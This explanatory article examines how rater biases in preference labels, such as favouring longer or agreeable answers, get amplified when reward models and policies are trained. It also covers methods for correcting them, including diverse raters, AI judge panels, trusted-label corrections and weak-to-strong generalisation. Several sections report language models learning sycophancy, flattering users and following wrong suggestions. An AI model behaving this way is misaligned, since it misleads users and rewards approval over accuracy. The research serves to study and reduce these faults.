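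Repeated training can also strengthen a bias even if the bias in the labels stays the same. If a developer trains in rounds with β at 0.5 and measures drift in each round from the previous round's policy, agreement in the opening example rises from 20% to 36%, 56% and then 74%. Two such rounds have the same effect as one round with half the penalty, because each round's weights multiply those of the round before.

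Fresh labels can also reduce the bias. Raters who prefer 300 words to 200 may dislike 900, but a reward model trained only on short answers has no data showing this. Having raters compare the policy's new, longer answers corrects the reward model's extrapolation. It does not remove a preference that raters still hold when they see those answers.

User feedback can also enlarge the bias. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, sycophantic replies made people more inclined to return, so users who like flattery may stay longer and supply a growing share of the ratings.

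### Findings on newer models

Recent work has followed amplification step by step. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait of the answers themselves, the change in one training step is

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The first theorem of Shapira and colleagues is the special case in which a single step leads from the starting model to the ideal policy.

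Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. When the suggestion was right in 10% or 25% of training questions, the model had learned almost no tendency to follow wrong suggestions by the end of training. When it was right in 50%, one of three runs ended up following nearly every wrong suggestion, as did two of three runs at both 75% and 90%. The summed covariances matched the measured change to within 0.016 on average.

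This experiment used no raters, and its reward was accurate. The model became sycophantic because agreeing was often correct in its training questions. This supports the concern that even warranted agreement in preference data could teach a broader habit of agreeing. The equation only accounts for changes between two known versions of a model and does not predict them. Runs with the same settings ended very differently.

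Actual training also falls short of the ideal policy in the theorems. On summarisation and safety tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n selection gained nearly as much reward as mathematically possible for a given drift from the starting model. PPO and two other common training methods gained much less. The theorems may therefore predict the direction of a change in a trained model better than its size.

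Sycophancy remains common in widely used models. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study by Cheng and colleagues, reports that people endorsed users' actions 39% of the time and that 11 models did so 49 percentage points more often. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew worse, including sycophancy.

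Neither comparison isolates training against a reward model as the cause. In the small open models that Yang, Zehr and colleagues followed, most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training.

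## Does recruiting different raters remove the bias?

Recruiting other kinds of raters helps only if they lean differently. Suppose several groups compare the same pairs of answers. Let b_g be the number of percentage points by which group g picks the longer answer too often, judged by the developer's target, and let w_g be the group's share of the labels. The bias in the pooled labels is the weighted average

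$$b_{\text{pool}}=\sum_g w_g\,b_g$$

If one group picks the longer answer 8 percentage points too often and another picks it 8 points too rarely, equal numbers of labels from each give a pooled bias of zero. If the two groups instead pick it 12 and 4 points too often, an equal mix has a bias of 8 points. No mix can bring the bias below 4 points, because a weighted average lies between its smallest and largest terms.

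Even opposite biases cancel only if each group supplies the right share of the labels. For example, if two groups have biases of +12 and −4, the first must supply exactly a quarter of the labels. A sample matched to a census sets these shares by population, so it reproduces the population's average bias, which may not be zero.

### What broader pools have changed

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to recruit a wider range of raters. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 models about topics they chose and scored the answers on a slider. The American and British samples roughly matched each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity.

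The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings. Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were American men, they tended to choose a model that the full US sample rated lower than the one a representative group of 100 chose.

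Longer answers still scored higher in PRISM, even though the models were told to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not sway raters. The effect was significant but may be small, because length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The longer answer also wins about as often in PRISM as in Chatbot Arena, which takes ratings from anyone who visits its website, so there is no sign that wider recruitment weakened the preference for length.

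For Community Alignment, a larger and more recent dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They also asked 15,000 people in the same countries to choose among answers written to express different values. People's choices varied widely within every country, but nearly all of the 21 language models that answered the same prompts in English leaned towards secular and individualist values. The models' range covered only 41% of participants.

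This uniformity limits what a diverse pool of raters can express. Developers usually draw the candidate answers independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they instead asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Models fine-tuned on comparisons of these more varied answers learned a chosen set of values much better. They beat the original model roughly 70% to 90% of the time, while models trained on ordinary candidates stayed close to 50%. The same limit applies to correcting a shared bias, because raters who dislike flattery cannot record that preference if every candidate answer flatters the user.

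Annotators in Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreeing with the user. The varied answers may help explain this, and so may the annotators' training, the attention tests they took, and the checks on their written explanations.

### Representation and accuracy

Most of these gains are in representation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. A pool without religious raters would misjudge what many users want, and adding them corrects this. But a reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is wrong for every group. Neither dataset's main experiments tested whether broader recruitment made labels more accurate. PRISM used participants' own ratings to measure how well a chosen model suited different people. In Community Alignment's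 fine-tuning experiments, a language model supplied the preferences, based on values the researchers had picked.

Recruiting a more diverse pool of raters can improve accuracy when groups make different mistakes. For example, raters outside Australia may believe that Sydney is its capital, and adding a few Australians would reduce that error. But adding them would not reduce a preference for confident answers that they share with the other raters.

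In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) simulated different raters by having a language model score answers in 14 roles, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. They then trained a small model to predict these scores from ten other automatic ratings. It explained 58% of the variation when each answer's score came from one randomly chosen role, and 70% when the score was the average of all 14. Averaging made the scores easier to predict by removing differences between roles, but it could not remove a preference that the language model showed in every role.

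### Experts, time and tools

Replacing raters can reduce a bias more than mixing them with new ones. In MultiPref, non-experts preferred the more verbose answer by 37 points and experts preferred it by about 31. An equal mix of the two groups would show a margin of about 34, so a developer who regards this preference as a bias would reduce it more by using the experts alone.

Experts cost more than crowdworkers, but if they are less biased, a few dozen of their labels can give as accurate an estimate as thousands of crowd labels. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often the longer of two answers is better. Crowdworkers' choices overstate the share by 8 percentage points and experts' choices by 4. When choices are close to evenly split, the sampling variance of n labels is about 2,500/n in squared percentage points. The expected squared error of 10,000 crowd labels is then 64 + 0.25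 = 64.25. Experts reach about the same error with 52 labels, since 16 + 2,500/52 is about 64.1. With 1,000 expert labels, the error falls to 18.5, of which 16 comes from the experts' own bias.

The remaining bias may still be large when the raters are experts, as JudgmentBench suggests: its US lawyers tended to favour longer documents. Guidelines can reduce differences between raters but also give them all the same new error. OpenAI's instruction to reward epistemic humility probably had this effect on InstructGPT's contractors.

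Unlike recruiting different raters, giving raters more time and tools can reduce the bias of every group at once. The best evidence comes from the work on Skywork-Reward-V2, where labels improved the reward model far more when annotators had to look up factual claims and run code than when they saw only the conversation and the answers. Allowing or advising raters to check may not be enough. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts, but the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors in assertive answers. The two studies differed in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of requiring checks. Checking also helps only with claims that raters can look up, so it does little to counter a preference for flattery in personal advice.

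### Raters who did not write the prompt

In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled labelling, produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than having other people rate the answers.

Shapira and colleagues start with two reasons raters might favour agreement with a mistaken user. A rater may know better but prefer the reply that seems kinder or more supportive. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the answer that matches it, which they call self-agreement. People who write a prompt that expresses a false belief usually hold that belief, so self-agreement should be strongest when they also rate the replies.

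Who rates a prompt can change which answer the reward model learns to favour. Suppose 20% of a rater pool holds a misconception, and raters compare an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. Those who hold the misconception choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and the others choose it 30% of the time. If raters are assigned at random, the group formula gives the agreeing answer 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour the correction. If people who hold the misconception write the prompts and rate the answers themselves, the weight on their group becomes 1 and the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons.

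Separating authors from raters helps less when the misconception is common. If 70% of the pool held it, independent raters would still choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time. Separation also wouldn't remove a preference for supportive replies among raters who don't hold the misconception. One drawback of separation is that raters have to guess whether an answer met the author's need, which the author would know.

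Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. They used existing public reward models and did not compare labels from prompt writers with labels from independent raters. Other results are only suggestive. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, but the experiments did not compare those ratings with ratings from uninvolved people. Community Alignment could support a partial test, because its annotators rated answers both to preset prompts and to prompts they had written. The two kinds of prompt probably differ in other ways, so a cleaner experiment would have prompt writers and strangers judge the same answers and then train a reward model on each set of labels.

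### Shared working conditions

Raters who differ in nationality, age and belief can still work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged strain from distressing material, heavy workloads or insecure contracts may change what raters reward. Annotation companies often concentrate staff in a few places under common schedules and policies, so strain could change many raters' judgments in the same way.

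In their simplest model, a fraction f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ. The overall probability changes by fδ. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the probability by 15 points, the pooled preference rises by 3 points. Starting from 50%, it reaches 53%, and the learned score difference between the two answers changes by 0.12. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by *e* to the power 1.2, or about 3.3.

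The 3-point shift is the same whether or not raters' errors are correlated. Correlation reduces how much information the labels provide. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. All of these values are illustrative, since nobody had measured such a correlation among preference raters when Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk wrote.

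They predict that strained raters favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user without conditions and delay practical advice. Raters should like such replies more as they see more distressing material, but only companies with rater records could check this. Outsiders could check whether models write this way mainly when prompts are about grief, loneliness or crisis. By their account, a model that developers had simply made friendlier would be warmer on every kind of prompt.

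The paper proposes a test but reports no results. Its pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model, saved at successive stages of training, to check whether the proposed measures of tone are reliable. The pilot could not show that strain caused any difference. Most public evidence of strain also comes from content moderation rather than preference rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company may make its model emotionally engaging on purpose.

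### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges do not tire or carry stress from one task to the next, and a developer can choose them from several companies, but their errors still overlap heavily. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge's answer as an error if it differed from the majority label. Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a string of zeros and ones, correlated the strings for all 36 pairs of judges, and put the average correlation into the formula for the effective number of raters.

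Hossain and colleagues used the same formula for judges choosing between two answers. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) applied it to judges deciding whether a product's description supported a stated fact, such as its colour. The last column below gives the effective number that an unlimited panel with the same average correlation would reach.

| Study and judges | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit |
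|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Kohli: the same 9 | Choosing the better answer | 0.44 | 1.99 | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 models, 2 prompts each | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
| Scarinci and colleagues: 7 models, 3 prompts each | Checking product facts | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

On the sentence task, the majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that the majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.94.

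Kohli also estimates that ten human labels on these items are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The comparison favours people because it counts the majority answer of the 100 annotators as correct, even when most of them made the same mistake. The estimate also treats annotators as interchangeable by drawing labels afresh for each item, so it leaves out any habit that one person carries from item to item.

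In Kohli's panel, choosing judge models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each developer left seven judges with an effective number of 1.93, lower than the 2.09 expected for seven judges with the panel's average correlation. The most accurate models tended to fail on the same hard items. Hossain and colleagues had predicted stronger correlations between models from the same developer, but found slightly weaker ones on one dataset and stronger ones on another.

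Scarinci and colleagues found a clearer gain. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, that difference raises the effective number of judges in a panel of three from about 1.5 to 1.8. Panels of three judges from different families were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for panels from a single family. However, each family supplied only one model, so the three judges from the same family were one model given three differently worded prompts. The accuracy figures may also be too high. Experts reviewed every case where the panel contradicted the original label, but the researchers accepted the labels in the other 89% of cases after auditing only 400 of them, so most errors that the panel shared with the original labels went uncounted.

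Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation between their errors more than mixing models from different companies did. Hossain and colleagues found error correlations of about 0.4 among leading models, whether or not they came from the same company, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open one. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent raters from 1.88 to 3.83. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% that a panel of three leading models achieved. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

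The effective number of judges can rise even as their decisions get worse. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues reversed up to a fifth of the reference labels, choosing pairs on which judges that tend to favour one position on the page had voted the same way. The majority was wrong on nearly all the reversed pairs, yet the measured correlation between judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Averaging the correlations over all pairs of judges and all items had hidden a group of judges that made the same errors on particular items.

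## Can a few trusted labels or a model of the rater correct the bias?

The developer in the earlier example wants to know how often the longer of two answers is better, but ordinary raters overstate that share by 8 percentage points. The developer cannot detect the overstatement from their labels alone, and even an unlimited number of these labels leaves a squared error of 0.08², or 0.0064. Trusted labels are a small set of judgements that the developer treats as the standard because experts, proofs or known answers have confirmed them. An estimate from n trusted labels has no such bias, and its variance is at most 0.25/n. With 40 trusted labels, the variance is at most 0.00625, slightly less than the squared error from unlimited ordinary labels.

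With 40 trusted labels, the typical error is still about 8 points, so neither estimate is good, but only the trusted one improves with more labels. With 400, its typical error is 2.5 points. Smaller biases take more trusted labels to beat, because the typical error equals the bias when the number of trusted labels is 0.25 divided by the square of the bias, written as a fraction. That number is about 156 for a bias of 4 points and 2,500 for 1 point.

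### Adding a correction to the cheap labels

Cheap labels are still useful, because they are often right. The developer can average them over a large collection of N items, then add the mean difference between trusted and cheap labels on n items that have both:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

Here f is the rater's label and y is the trusted expert's label, and each equals 1 if it favours the longer answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose raters favour the longer answer in 58% of 100,000 pairs. Experts then label 400 of those pairs, drawn at random, and favour the longer answer in 51% of them, while the raters favoured it in 59% of the same 400. The difference is −8 percentage points, and adding it to the original 58% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

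Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, using a model's predictions as the cheap labels. The bias cancels because it enters the two sums with opposite signs, and nearly all the remaining error comes from the n differences. If raters and experts disagree on 10% of pairs, each difference has a variance of 0.10 − 0.08², or 0.094, and 400 of them give a typical error of 1.5 points. Reaching the same error with trusted labels alone would take about 1,070 pairs. At 30% disagreement, the variance is 0.294, and the developer would get a smaller error by using only the trusted labels. Later versions of the method multiply the cheap labels by a weight chosen to keep the variance low.

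*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the limits of these savings. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2025 that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Another 2025 result shows that the weighted version can do worse than trusted labels alone when the two kinds of label correlate too weakly for the size of the trusted set.

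A few trusted labels can be enough because they only have to determine what the imperfect labels cannot. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a model that learns from several imperfect sources. Disagreements between the sources show how their errors differ but not the error they share. For squared error and linear learners, Li and Cai prove that the number of trusted labels needed to weight m sources depends on at most m − 1 unresolved quantities, however many features the model uses.

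The correction also requires that the experts' items be a random sample of the whole collection and that the experts be free of the bias. If the experts like long answers as much as the raters do, y and f contain the same error, and it cancels in their difference. A preference for length therefore counts as a bias only where it departs from the trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected AI judges for favouring longer text, which helped where the human standard did not also favour it. On a set of news summaries where people's scores also rose with length, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 0.52 to 0.43.

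### How ABC-Align corrects a reward model

A reward model has far more to learn than one percentage, but each step of its training follows an average. This average, the gradient, gives the direction in which to change the parameters so as to reduce the penalty on the labels. ABC-Align corrects the gradient in much the same way as the percentage above. It takes a small set of comparisons with trusted labels, a large set without them, and a "teacher", usually a language model, that can label both. At each step it computes three gradients and combines them:

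$$\hat g=g_{\text{teacher},n}+a\,(g_{\text{trusted},n}-g_{\text{teacher},n})+b\,(g_{\text{teacher},N}-g_{\text{teacher},n})$$

The subscripts n and N mark the small and the large set. If B is the teacher's bias, the combined gradient has a bias of (1 − a)B, whatever the value of b. Earlier methods fix a at 1, which removes the bias completely. But then the variance cannot fall below S/n, where S is the part of the variance in the trusted gradients that the teacher's gradients do not predict. Frankel and colleagues let a fall below 1, accepting some bias in return for less variance. With unlimited teacher labels, the best value is

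$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

The same formula applies to the percentage in the opening example. If the true share is 50% and raters and experts disagree on 10% of pairs, S is about 0.086.

| Trusted labels | Best a | Typical error with a = 1 | Typical error with best a | Bias left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 9.3 points | 6.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 40 | 0.75 | 4.6 points | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
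| 400 | 0.97 | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |

When there are few trusted labels, the method deliberately leaves part of the bias in place to reduce the expected error of any single estimate. But the remaining bias points the same way every time, so unlike sampling error, it will not cancel over repeated rounds of training with fresh labels. A developer mainly worried about shared bias may prefer the full correction.

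In practice nobody knows B, and a chance difference between teacher and trusted labels can look like a bias. For reinforcement learning, ABC-Align splits the trusted examples into halves, computes the difference between the trusted and teacher gradients in each half, and multiplies the two differences. On average, independent noise cancels in the product, leaving the square of the bias. For reward models, ABC-Align adjusts a and b after every step to reduce a similar estimate of the squared error.

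### What the ABC-Align experiments tested

The synthetic experiment most closely resembles a shared rater bias. Frankel and colleagues defined the true reward as a weighted sum of 20 features and tilted the teacher's reward by an adjustable amount in one fixed direction. The learner had 50 trusted comparisons and 5,000 from the teacher. When the tilt was small, ABC-Align did nearly as well as training on the teacher's labels alone, and better than methods that keep a at 1. As the tilt grew, ABC-Align gave more weight to the trusted labels and its accuracy declined gradually.

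The team then trained the final layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a public set of about 80,000 comparisons. They kept the original labels on 1% to 10% of the comparisons, and in the main tests they reversed 5% to 20% of the other labels at random. With 1% trusted labels and 20% reversals, ABC-Align correctly predicted 77% of unseen choices, compared with 70% for PP-SSL (an earlier method that keeps a at 1) and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. Because random reversals are independent noise, this result shows a gain in efficiency, not the removal of a shared bias.

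A smaller test used real models as teachers, with trusted labels for 5% of the comparisons. Frankel and colleagues report that these models disagreed with people mostly about style, such as verbosity and formatting.

| Teacher | Agreement with human labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
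| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every teacher, but the last row is puzzling. Accuracy rose from 66% to 71% even though the teacher agreed with people only half the time, so its labels provided no information about their preferences. Frankel and colleagues do not explain this gain. Some of the advantage in the other rows may therefore also come from a side effect of the training procedure.

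In all these reward-model tests, both the "trusted" labels and the labels used to grade the result were ordinary preference labels. ABC-Align brought the teacher closer to the raters, which would not remove any bias in the raters themselves. An experiment on school mathematics avoided this problem by using correct answers as the trusted signal. With trusted scores for 5% of the problems, the trained policy solved 72.1% of new ones, and PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

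### Modelling harsh and lenient raters

Another approach is to describe how raters err and to subtract the error. Educational testing has long done this for examiners who mark harshly. The model that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied to ratings of summaries gives the log-odds that rater j awards output n the mark k, and not the mark just below it, on criterion i:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}$$

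θ is the quality of the output, δ the difficulty of the criterion and ρ the rater's severity. One extra unit of severity divides the odds of the higher mark by *e*, about 2.7. The thresholds τ describe how each rater uses the scale, including whether the rater avoids its ends. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above the human-written summaries. Severe raters had scored one of them, and at least one of those raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

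The model needs overlap between raters. If one group scores only system A and another scores only system B, low marks could come from severe raters or a weak system. Collecting one rating per item saves money, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT, but the raters must then be linked in some other way. In the summary data, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, which linked them.

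A few outputs of known quality would also let the developer correct leniency shared by the whole pool, which can't be done by comparing raters with one another. If experts establish that 50 summaries have an average quality of 1.0 and the fitted model puts them at 1.5, the pool is lenient by half a unit, and the developer can subtract that amount from every estimate. Leniency cancels when a rater compares two answers, so a model for preference labels would instead need a term for each rater's response to length or agreement. The developer would still need trusted labels to determine the average of that term across raters.

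### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to identify individual choices that reflect a bias. They add a reliability factor w to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w(r_A-r_B)}},\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-D)}}$$

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, t is a threshold, and k sets how sharply w falls around t. With k at 10 and t at 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a w of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02, so it has almost no effect on the scores. D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids a bias that the question often triggers keeps nearly full weight.

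One such trap is the Linda problem. People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate and often judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

Horter and colleagues used two collections of such questions, of 205 and about 29,000 items. They paired each correct answer with one that fits a known bias, and simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against that reward model. Before training, the policy chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time on the larger collection. The table shows its accuracy after training.

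| Biased labels per correct label | Ordinary training | Training with w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Ordinary training followed the biased majority almost completely, much as the earlier account of optimisation pressure would predict. Weighted training favoured the correct answers despite that majority. When two answers have nearly equal scores, each label affects those scores in proportion to its weight, w. With three biased labels for each correct one, the correct answer scores higher only if correct labels have, on average, more than three times the weight of biased ones.

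Reducing every weight equally does not help. With w at 0.1 throughout, the score differences that best fit the raters' choices are ten times as large, and the ranking of the answers is unchanged. In the experiments, policies trained with w fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did about as badly as those trained with w at 1. The method therefore fails if every choice in the data reflects the bias to the same degree, because a low weight can remove a biased label's influence but cannot reverse the label, and there are no better labels to favour.

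A flagging model that shares the raters' bias is worse, because it gives low weight to the raters who resisted the bias. To guard against this, Horter and colleagues checked the flagging model on 20 examples with trusted labels for each type of bias in the larger collection, and reversed its scores if it tended to flag the wrong answer. After this step it identified the biased answer 82.2% of the time. They also used a validation set to choose the values of k and t that best separated correct from biased answers.

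The benefit depended heavily on the flagging model's accuracy. The policy improved by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training for all 21 types of bias on which the flagging model was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the flagging scores and found that the resulting weights still did more good than harm when accuracy was as low as 57%. However, they did not train new models on those weights, and random noise is milder than an error that the flagging model shares with the raters.

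These experiments used simulated raters with biases that textbooks explain. A language model can recognise the Linda problem because its training data probably include the solution. It may be much worse at recognising flattery in advice about a quarrel, where language models often flatter too.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Trusted labels would not have to cover every task if a reward model trained on them generalised correctly to the rest. A developer might have experts check 10,000 answers to easy questions without time pressure, train a reward model on those labels alone, and use it on questions too hard for the experts. The developer hopes the model learns to recognise correct answers rather than answers people would approve. But on easy questions that people judge well, the labels fit both rules equally well, so how the model generalises determines which rule it applies to hard questions.

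Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels, gives some grounds for optimism, though less for biases that raters share. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the 2023 finding that a GPT-4-level model can recover a substantial part of its advantage over GPT-2 when all its labels come from a GPT-2-level model. Li and Cai suggest that one reason is that the stronger model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In their example, weak models with the same average squared error of 5 leave the stronger model with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether it can represent their largest errors. A strong model can easily represent a preference for longer answers, so there is less reason to expect it to filter out that bias.

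*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the best recent result on preference data. The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters on labels from one with half a billion, and measured how much of the performance gap between the two the larger model recovered. Two researchers spent a week tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels, so trusted labels guided the search for a method even though none entered the training data. The true labels were themselves preference labels, so recovering them would include recovering the raters' biases. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, too small to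 distinguish from chance.

Spurious attributes make generalisation less reliable. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers pictures of cows, which usually stand in pastures, and camels, which usually stand in deserts. The paper proves, for a simplified regression model, that a student with enough labels beats its teacher if exceptions, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in the student's data and the teacher's. If they are not equally common, the student can fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited labels. Easy and hard questions could differ in a similar way, such as in how often the longer answer is better. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, likewise found that the strong model often does worse than its weak supervisors when new data differ from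 the training data.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on easy cases carries over to hard ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the probe, and several methods that use no labels, to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt also said that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation, so the methods are more likely to pick it up instead of truth.

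On political statements, nearly all the methods sorted claims by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true. The methods were also about as confident about claims of political value, which have no agreed answer, as about mathematics. The probe trained on easy cases did better at detecting malicious computer commands. It ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, which might generalise better than probes.

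Small sets of trusted labels work well when they come from the task itself. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small labelled set to train a filter that predicts when a weak teacher's labels are right. Students trained on the labels that passed the filter did about as well as students trained on true answers. The tasks were general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, which all have answers that someone can check.

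### Where trusted labels run out

For some tasks, nobody can supply a trusted label. Experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer to an open conceptual question, and the effects of career advice may take decades to appear. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways people would not notice. A method can fail on such a task without anyone realizing, because there are no known answers to check it against.

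When people cannot check some tasks, trusted labels cannot come from a random sample of all tasks, so the correction has to rely on the tasks people can check. Suppose raters overrate agreeable answers by 2 points on checkable questions and by 14 points on the rest. The trusted labels will show a bias of 2 points. Subtracting 2 points everywhere removes the bias on checkable questions, the only ones where the developer can test the correction, but leaves a bias of 12 points on the others. Measuring the bias at several levels of difficulty could show whether it grows as checking becomes harder, but applying that trend to questions nobody can check requires assuming that it continues there.

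## Can a known bias be removed from the reward model?

When developers know which feature of an answer attracts undeserved credit, they can try to correct the scores and leave the labels as they are. Most such methods treat a score as the sum of what the answer deserves and a bonus for the feature:

$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b\big(c(y)\big)$$

Here c(y) measures the feature, such as the number of words, and b is the bonus a response gets for that measurement. Subtracting an estimate of b should leave the deserved score r\*. Developers can make this correction while training the reward model, after training it, or while training the policy against it. At every stage they have to decide how much of the link between the feature and the score is undeserved.

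### How subtracting too much punishes good answers

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that every 100 extra words make an answer better by 0.2 on average, and that raters add an undeserved bonus of 0.4 for the same 100 words. If the reward model measures quality perfectly but also learns the bonus, its scores rise by 0.6 for every 100 words. A developer who plots scores against length sees the total of 0.6 but can't tell from the plot how much of it is bias.

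A user asks how to bleed a radiator. A short answer leaves out the first step, turning the heating off. A full guide is 300 words longer, includes that step, and is better by 0.5. A padded answer adds 300 words of repetition to the short one and is no better.

| Advantage over the short answer | Full guide | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward model's score | 1.7 | 1.2 |
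| Score after subtracting 0.6 per 100 words | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Score after subtracting 0.4 per 100 words | 0.5 | 0 |

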